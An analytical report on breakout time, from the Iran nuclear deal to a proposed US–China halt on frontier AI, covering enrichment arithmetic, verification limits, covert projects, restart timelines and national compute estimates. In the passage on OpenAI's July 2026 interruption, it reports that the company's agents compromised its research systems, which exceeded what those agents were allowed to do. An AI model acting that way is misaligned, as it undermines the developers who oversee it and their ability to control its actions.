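# Breakout time in an agreement to halt frontier AI, and how it depends on the US–China capability gap

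## What is breakout time, and what did it do in the Iran nuclear deal?

In arms control, breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement would need to reach what the agreement forbids. The term is best known from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, in which American negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. Economists and AI researchers now apply the idea to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would stop building more capable AI.

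An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to users. There are hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, and an automatic process gradually adjusts the weights until the results are good. Frontier training aims to match or exceed the best existing models, and it takes thousands of chips. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use are together called compute. Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

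A halt agreement is an agreement between states to stop training AI systems more capable than existing ones, or than a set limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs) and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is below what developers had already used by 2025. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices)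 outside a monitored site. Research towards superintelligence would also stop, and the halt could last for decades.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, published a looser design in *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A. The year-by-year scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. Frontier development stops in 2035, once AI can match the best human experts, and resumes in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that training would continue until the pause under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Nearly all AI chips would sit in data centres that each side could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and assume that a cheating government would hide the rest.

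Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an economic model of such agreements to examine how long each country would have to respond to a secret advance by the other, and how that time changes during a pause. AI has no settled equivalent of a bomb's worth of uranium, but governments built the Iran nuclear deal around a similar measure of time, and that case shows how they arrived at the number and what it was useful for.

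### One bomb's worth of uranium

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sets the quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

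Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to under 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Iran enriches uranium by turning it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges, where the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235.

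Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The arithmetic starts from a balance: all the uranium that goes in as feed must come out as either product or waste, and so must all the uranium-235. If x_f, x_p and x_w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, then each kilogram of product needs this many kilograms of feed:

(x_p − x_w) / (x_f − x_w)

The separative work, for F kilograms of feed, P of product and W of waste, is:

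P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Strategic Simplicity's newsletter post *Coming Up Short* calculates what Iran would need to turn 3.67% uranium into 90% uranium with 1.5% left in the waste. Each kilogram of product takes about 40 kilograms of feed and 40 SWU, so 25 kilograms take about 1,000 kilograms of feed and 1,000 SWU. Making the 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% feed takes another 4,700 SWU, or 4.7 SWU a kilogram.

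Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 3.67% uranium-235 takes more work than enriching it from 3.67% to 90%. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, but only about 180 more to reach 90%. So a country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done most of the work of reaching 90%.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, estimated Iran's position in 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. One bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its first type, the IR-1, and each had been delivering between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate they deliver 9,000 SWU a year between them, and 5,000 divided by 9,000 is 0.56 of a year, or six to seven months. (The lower rate gives almost nine.) But Iran also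 held between 7.5 and 8 tonnes of uranium at about 3.5%, and with that as feed the time dropped to three months. Another 9,000 or so IR-1s stood idle. Heinonen ran the sum for those too, and for the 6,500 machines that press reports expected a deal to allow:

| Working IR-1 centrifuges | From natural uranium | From 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
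| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7–8 months, with the stock cut to 500 kg |

None of these reaches a year, and Heinonen wanted to know what figures Washington was using.

### How the limits added up to twelve months

Before the negotiations, the common estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It had enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen bombs after further enrichment, plus about 200 kilograms enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one more. Uranium at 20% has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, as Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson point out in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

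The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited each factor in the breakout calculation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, the deal cut the number of enriching centrifuges from about 10,200 to 5,060 for ten years, all of them IR-1s. The surplus machines went into storage, along with the pipes, vacuum pumps and chemical traps that had joined them into production lines, under seals that alert the IAEA to tampering. For fifteen years Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, so it had to sell, ship out or dilute the rest.

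It took limits on both centrifuges and enriched uranium to bring breakout time near a year. If each machine produced 1 SWU per year, Heinonen's higher figure, Iran would have needed less than two and a half months to finish a bomb's worth with 5,060 centrifuges and its old stock of low-enriched uranium, because only about 1,000 SWU of work remained. Without that stock but with 10,200 centrifuges running, it would have needed about six months. With both limits, 5,060 machines starting from natural uranium take just under twelve months. The 300 kilograms that Iran could keep shorten that somewhat, while a lower output per machine lengthens it. The 3.67% enrichment cap kept Iran from holding its permitted stock in a more concentrated form.

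Strategic Simplicity's month-by-month version is more realistic because it assumes that a defecting Iran installs two new cascades a month (a cascade is a linked group of centrifuges, here about 170). Iran then has its 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% uranium at the end of the seventh month and needs almost two more months for the last step. Rearranging the cascades for higher enrichment adds time, bringing the total close to a year. American intelligence reached a similar figure while the deal was in force. The January 2019 threat assessment concluded that the time had gone from "a few months to about one year" (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2021).

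The deal's limits on advanced centrifuges kept Iran's total enrichment capacity constant through year 13. After that, the estimated breakout time would have begun to fall below one year.

### Why a year

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the goal for breakout time was to leave enough time to organise an international response to any Iranian move.

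In a Washington Institute fact sheet, Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time, and the split depends a good deal on how Iran cheats. If Iran broke the limits openly, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which they collect by wiping surfaces at a site for traces of uranium. Results take at least two months. A suspicious result calls for a second set of samples, and collecting those and hearing Iran's explanations takes at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave three or four months to act, which he considered far too short. If breakout took a full twelve months, the same delay would leave about nine, less any time spent arguing over what the samples meant.

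Analysts disagreed about what those months were for. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that a short breakout time would leave only a military response. A longer one leaves room for sanctions and talks. In a critique published in February 2015 by FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, Gary Gambill doubted that the extra time for sanctions and talks would help much. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and Gambill saw little reason to think that negotiations would change the mind of a government already rushing to build a bomb. The prospect of a prompt strike might deter such a government better than the prospect of long deliberation.

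The one-year figure also had a political purpose. Gary Samore, formerly Obama's coordinator for arms control, said the administration needed it to sell the deal to Congress and allies. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service much the same in 2021, but also described breakout time as a useful frame for negotiating technical limits. The concept could have served both purposes. Nothing in the physics requires twelve months specifically, but the number had to be long enough for diplomacy and simple enough to defend in public.

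### What the number left out

Breakout estimates often assume the worst case, and analysts who use the same method can still get results months apart. Davenport and Masterson write that analysts must judge how fast Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges, how many would break in the process, how many new ones it could install and how much uranium it would waste. Iran's advanced centrifuges had a short public record, so analysts partly had to guess their output. One defence of assuming the worst case is that a government that wants warning should plan for the fastest plausible route. This seems right as long as nobody treats the estimate as a forecast.

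Gambill, by contrast, thought the official estimate of one year was too long. It assumed that Iran would start no extra centrifuges after expelling the inspectors, and Gambill doubted that disconnecting the machines would delay Iran for that long. North Korea had reversed similar steps faster than expected, and Albright's institute could not think of a way to disable centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. The final deal partly addressed this objection by removing the pipes and pumps as well as the machines. Strategic Simplicity's model, which lets Iran add centrifuges every month, still gives a breakout time of about a year for the machines Iran had then.

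The stock limit was easier to cheat on. Gambill, quoting the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, calls low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". A cap on it holds only if Iran keeps shipping out the excess, and Iran could fake a transport problem and let the stock grow. Heinonen called this kind of slow cheating "creep-out" and noted that Iran's stock had already risen above the level implied by a 2013 interim agreement.

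Another objection is that 27 kilograms of uranium are not a weapon. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, machine the core, build the explosive package around it and fit the whole to a missile. When the talks ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies estimated that this work would take about a year and that Iran could do it alongside the enrichment, so the total was also about a year. In 2020 a leaked Israeli assessment estimated six months for the material and two years for the bomb. A single untested bomb is also a poor deterrent. A state that wanted several would need more uranium and more time, and the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that estimates for one device therefore exaggerate the danger. The best reply is that enrichment is the step inspectors can see and count, while a state can do much of the later work in small, undeclared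 buildings. A later endpoint would be closer to what people fear, but outsiders could not tell how near Iran was to reaching it.

The most serious gap in the breakout calculation is secret sites. The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use plants it had declared and inspectors visited, but the American government long judged that it would more probably use hidden ones, which arms-control specialists call "sneak-out". Heinonen listed precedents that escaped notice for a time, including the Soviet centrifuge programme, the early Iraqi and Libyan efforts, the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant. Defenders of the deal did not claim that the calculation covered secret sites. They pointed to the monitoring of the whole supply chain, which ran for 25 years at uranium mines and mills and for 20 years at centrifuge workshops, and to a procedure for getting inspectors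 into a disputed site within 24 days. To cheat in secret, Iran would have had to rebuild every step from ore to gas to centrifuge outside this monitoring, or divert material from monitored sites without being noticed. Neither the IAEA nor the American government has publicly described evidence that Iran was producing weapons material at a hidden site. That fits the defenders' case, but it could also mean that a plant was too well hidden to be found.

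Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. After 2019 Iran's breakout time fell steeply, while American agencies kept reporting that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. For this reason, Davenport and Masterson argued for pairing technical limits with work on what the Iranian government feared and wanted.

### From a year to a week

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them, notifying the IAEA in advance. Estimated breakout time was three to six months by June 2020 and three to four months by that December. In March 2022 an American official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week". By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to become weapons-grade.

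Restoring the 2015 limits on Iran's uranium stock and centrifuges would not have restored a breakout time of one year. State Department officials acknowledged this, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges and no agreement could take that knowledge away. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, using centrifuges that each deliver roughly 6 SWU a year. Strategic Simplicity estimates that, at that pace, breakout would take four to five months under the 2015 limits, and six or seven months even if Iran gave up all its centrifuges and enriched uranium. These estimates assume that Iran has the machines ready to install, which nobody outside the country can now check.

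Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again from 28 February 2026. Enrichment appears to have stopped. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) cites people familiar with the assessments on how long Iran would need to build a finished weapon, which takes longer than breakout. The estimate was three to six months before the 2025 strikes and nine months to a year after them, and two months of renewed war did not change it. One reason is that, as far as anyone knows, Iran's enriched uranium survived. When the 2025 strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

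Large-scale fighting has mostly ended, but there is no settlement. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) describes an American naval blockade, Iranian leaders who demand that Washington make the first concession, and Omani and Qatari mediators. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, insists that no enriched uranium will leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

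The IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since June 2025, although its guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium of this kind. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 bombing began, but the agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack.

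## What would count as breakout from an AI halt?

Inspectors may have lost track of Iran's uranium, but they know how much a bomb requires. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues would have preferred their draft agreement to limit what an AI model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limited training computation to 10^24 FLOP, a cautious guess. That limit would become outdated as algorithms improve, since better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, a training run at the limit would match one that uses nine times as much computation today, which is partly why they also want to ban much algorithmic research.

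An AI breakout time therefore means little unless its endpoint is specified. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a catalogue of research questions, uses the term in two ways. The first is the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, such as making advanced chips in secret or building a hidden data centre. The second is the time needed to succeed at dangerous AI development once a serious effort begins. A country could be a few months from completing a hidden data centre but still years from developing dangerous AI.

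### Four finish lines

The earliest point that could count as breakout is restarting a forbidden training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses this point to decide how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which should let the members stay ahead of that country.

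A training run could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP with fairly little hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Those chips would need nearly two years to reach 10^24, but 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, would need only a week. The resulting model might be no better than those already in use, so a government could cross the limit without gaining on its rival.

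Governments may care more about when the other side's AI becomes better than their own. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calls the country with the more capable AI at the start of the halt the leader, and the other the follower. The halt freezes the leader's best model, and a follower that defects breaks out when its AI passes that level. Gan estimates that this takes 12 months for a follower six months behind. The measure fails when the two countries are equally capable, because any advance puts the defector ahead and the breakout time is zero.

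Even a follower that passes the frozen level may not gain a lasting lead. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower defects on the first day of a 36-month halt and overtakes a leader that waits out the whole halt. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something with it.

For equal rivals, Gan instead counts a breakout as complete once the defector has built a decisive lead, and tries values between 6 and 18 months of full-speed progress. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly proposes that the most stable agreement is the one under which cheating adds least to the cheater's chance of winning the race. If AI chips only report what their owners run on them, either side could abandon the agreement quickly, but the other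 could resume just as quickly. If the chips themselves block forbidden training, a country that had secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips. The agreement that is easier to break may therefore give the cheater the smaller lead. A problem with defining breakout this way is that nobody knows how long a lead has to be before it is decisive.

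The most distant threshold for breakout is AI that can improve itself without people, or superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, and they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not measure how close a developer was to building it, so their draft agreement treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to do so. One pause proposal modelled on the Iran deal sets the threshold somewhat earlier, at AI that does all the work of improving itself or that could help someone release an engineered virus, and sets a target breakout time of at least two to three years.

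### One defection, four breakout times

Suppose a halt begins when the leader's AI can automate the engineering part of AI research, and the follower is six months behind. On the first day, one country resumes full-speed development and the other does nothing. As with Iran, breakout time measures what a country could do if nobody stopped it. The table uses the assumptions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, plus a guess that either country would need one month to clear its installed chips of other work and start a training run.

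| Finish line | Follower defects | Leader defects |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a frontier training run | 1 month | 1 month |
| Passing the rival's frozen level | 12 months | already past it |
| Going as far beyond the frozen frontier as the leader could in 12 months at full speed | about 39 months | 12 months |
| AI that outperforms human scientists in every field | about 48 months | 18 months |

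One official could honestly report that the follower's breakout time was a month and another that it was four years, on the same day.

The figures of 39 and 48 months come from continuing the model's equation for the follower while the leader stays halted; Gan does not give them. The follower slows down after month 12 because most of its earlier progress came from the leader's methods, and once it is in front it has nothing left to copy. Its own research then runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace, a percentage that follows from the scenario's assumptions and not from data on Chinese laboratories. The result depends heavily on this percentage. A follower with as much research capacity as the leader would reach the last finish line in about 20 months.

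### Leaving, diverting and hiding

A country could defect openly. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly set out what happens when one state wants to leave, and that none specified conditions for ending the agreement as a whole. Four months' notice would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements compared in an earlier study. A government in a hurry could also ignore the notice period and expel the inspectors. Either way, the other side would know at once, although the defector might have been preparing for some time. Finke warns that if a halt had a fixed end date, developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. Verification does not prevent open violations, so Scher and colleagues would rely on diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, on disrupting the project.

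A country could also let inspectors stay while misusing the chips it has declared. About 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check whether those chips were running existing models, which is called inference, or training new ones. A cheating government would try to pass off training as inference. This is the closest match to the one-year estimate for Iran, which covered a breakout using Iran's declared plants.

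The equivalent of "sneak-out" is a covert project, in which a state develops AI on chips that the inspectors do not know about. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* estimates about a 20% chance that such a project will overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act, in the first ten years. It also cites a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Another colleague puts the chance that the deal breaks down or badly degrades over the same decade at about 50%.

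These are personal judgements, and the 20% is slightly at odds with Kokotajlo's view that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects. Part of the explanation may be that Plan A would make AI companies publish their training methods, which a hidden project could copy.

Breakout also depends on whether the declared projects keep advancing. In Plan A they advance until 2035, so a small covert project has to catch up with systems that are still improving. During a complete halt, even a slow covert project would eventually pass the declared projects.

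### How AI differs from uranium

AI models help researchers build better models, whereas enriched uranium does not make a centrifuge spin faster. The pause proposal modelled on the Iran deal is based on this difference. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI would take less time than going from 60% to 80%, because researchers would have better tools. A model at the 80% mark might be harmless in itself and still leave inspectors too little time to catch someone who trained its successor. The proposal would therefore cap AI capability according to how long it would take to get from the cap to dangerous AI, and lower the cap if that time shrank.

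Gan's scenario follows the same pattern. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms all human scientists, and the first half of that distance takes about 15 of those months. Much of this pattern comes from Gan's assumption that the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end as at the beginning.

Like AI research, uranium enrichment speeds up towards the end. By the time Iran has uranium at 3.67%, it has done about four-fifths of the work for a bomb. The 2015 negotiators knew this and based their limits on the time remaining, much as the AI proposal recommends. But a centrifuge's output does not depend on how much uranium it has already enriched, and the negotiators could calculate the time remaining with a formula, which nobody has for AI research.

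The chips that train frontier models also run them for customers and support safety research, so a halt that lets people keep using today's AI has to leave the chips running. By contrast, a country that puts its centrifuges into storage can buy reactor fuel abroad and loses little else. Scher and colleagues accept leaving the chips running, and acknowledge the worry that this makes breakout time too short. They think that without existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for a breakout.

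A trained model is somewhat like a stock of low-enriched uranium, because it stores work already done. But shipping uranium abroad removes it from Iran's stock, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in under five hours. A follower that stole the leader's weights would reach the frozen level the same day, but would need more training to go past it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes security at AI developers as far short of what would stop a determined state.

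By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so those weights can no longer be recalled. MIRI's draft leaves them in circulation but forbids anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Some advocates of a halt would go further and delete the weights of the strongest unpublished models.

The Iran deal restrained one country, which had no bomb. A US–China halt would restrain two, and each would want an estimate of the other's breakout time. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Washington would therefore worry about China catching up, while Beijing would worry about the United States extending its lead, which catch-up time does not measure. A government that catches its rival training a forbidden model can also respond by restarting its own programme,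 whereas nobody planned to answer an Iranian breakout by enriching more uranium.

AI looks easier to control than uranium in one respect. Most of the special materials in a centrifuge have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and only the German company Zeiss can supply the optics. Governments could limit the supply of the best new chips by supervising a handful of firms, and a secret factory for such chips would be much harder to equip than a secret enrichment plant.

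A government could still make weaker AI chips in older factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives 1.3-fold and fivefold losses of performance as examples, but does not settle on a figure. The narrow supply chain would most slow a covert project that had to make its own chips, and it would matter more the longer a halt lasted. It would not stop a country from using chips it already had when it left the agreement.

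## How quickly could each country resume frontier training after leaving openly?

A country that leaves a halt openly does not need to hide its training, so it can use every chip it has declared. It would free chips from other work, load stored weights, bring its researchers and data back together, and then train, refine and test the new model. No country has restarted AI development after a long halt, so the evidence on timing comes from ordinary model releases and a short interruption at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

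### From leaving to a finished model

Freeing chips for frontier training takes days. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025. A halt would move the research half to other work, and a restart would move it back. OpenAI made a similar shift in August 2026, when it restricted work on its strongest models, the Astra family, because early evidence suggested that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, for one type of training, the number of chips working on Astra models fell by 59% within a week, and increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Taking chips away from customers should be no harder technically, but people would lose a service they rely on, and data centres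 built to answer users may lack the fast links between chips that a large training run needs.

Loading the weights takes hours at most. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so if the halt interrupted a run halfway through, the company could resume from the last copy and do only the second half.

Reassembling the people, software and data could take weeks or much longer, and there is less evidence about this step than any other. Under MIRI's draft, research on better training methods would stop. After several years, many engineers would have changed jobs, and their old code might not suit the newer chips. Developers also run many smaller experiments to test their methods before a long run, as an Anthropic researcher explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Chips, money and staff don't guarantee success. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026)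 calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training.

AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, would speed up this step. OpenAI found that agents are especially good at fixing problems in its research systems, and attendance has fallen at the help sessions some teams held for researchers. If a halt let people keep using existing models, these agents would be available on the day training restarted.

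The interruption at OpenAI began on 20 July 2026, after the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service that runs training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Compute for this kind of training fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. A government rushing to resume training after a halt could skip the new safeguards, but its team would not have been doing this work a week earlier.

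Outside estimates usually put the largest pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict text, at three to four months, according to gw. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches the model to use what it has learned. Developers don't publish how long post-training and safety tests take. gw infers that five or six months separated Spud, the base model OpenAI finished around March 2026, from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. If pretraining took three or four of those months, about two were left for any preparation and post-training that did not overlap with it.

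A restarting country might not have to wait for a new pretraining run to improve its models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training. So a country that had kept a good base model could resume reinforcement learning within weeks and have a somewhat better model before its new pretraining run finished.

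### The arithmetic of a training run

The length of a run follows from a simple division:

time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

A run of 10^27 operations would take about 146 days on 100,000 H100s, or 29 days on 500,000. These estimates use the common assumption of 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to define an H100-equivalent. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^19 operations a second.

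Those times double if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit numbers. The same run then takes about 290 days on 100,000 chips and 58 days on 500,000. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* thinks frontier developers now mostly use 8-bit numbers for pretraining.

The same commenter estimated that training OpenAI's Spud and Anthropic's Mythos, two models from early 2026, took about 10^27 operations each, assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation. That is ten times the 10^26 operations that many people still associate with frontier training, and a thousand times MIRI's limit.

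Training runs have probably grown since. The largest run with a reasonably firm estimate used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations. A trend gives only a weak estimate of the compute for any one model, so it makes sense to do the calculation for both sizes.

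### How many chips each country has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. According to a later Epoch AI count of all AI chips, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, though some of the companies' chips were not yet running and some serve foreign customers.

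Much of that compute runs advertising systems and other business software. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million. The totals must be higher now, since OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

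Estimates for China are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up four sources:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and about 1.8 million of them are in China. Two other counts would together raise the figure for China to about 2.2 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips, and Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, compared with the 650,000 that ChinaTalk counted.

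China is short of chips more than of buildings or power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data-centre capacity for all uses at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one. The gap in AI chips is several times wider and likely to grow, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia.

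Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite images and Huawei's chip sales. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat those could remove, and therefore how much power the servers could draw. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

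A country that left a halt couldn't quickly close such a gap by building data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. Buildings there have taken about two years from the first shell to full operation. Installing servers in a finished building takes about three months.

The table gives the length of a run on different sets of chips, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

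| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | 10^27 operations | 5 × 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| A tenth of all AI chips in China | 220,000 | 66 days | 11 months |
| A tenth of the five US developers' chips | 610,000 | 24 days | 4 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 13 days | 2 months |

This comparison favors China because it counts every AI chip in the country but only the chips that five American companies were using a year ago. Even so, the American run is almost three times as fast.

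A tenth is an arbitrary share. The Chinese government could order companies to pool their chips, and a run on about 28% of them would match an American run on a tenth of US chips. Washington could also order pooling, and it has more chips to draw on. Coordinating sites would be harder for Beijing than pooling chips, because a run on 220,000 H100-equivalents needs nearly three sites the size of Horinger working together.

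Many of China's chips are also poorly suited to training. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which have plenty of fast memory for running models but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a chip of the same generation. Nvidia would not repair smuggled chips in a large cluster, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well Chinese engineers could repair them. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in one of DeepSeek's models to training on Huawei chips. If problems like these cut utilisation from 40% to 25%, the 11-month run would take about 17 months.

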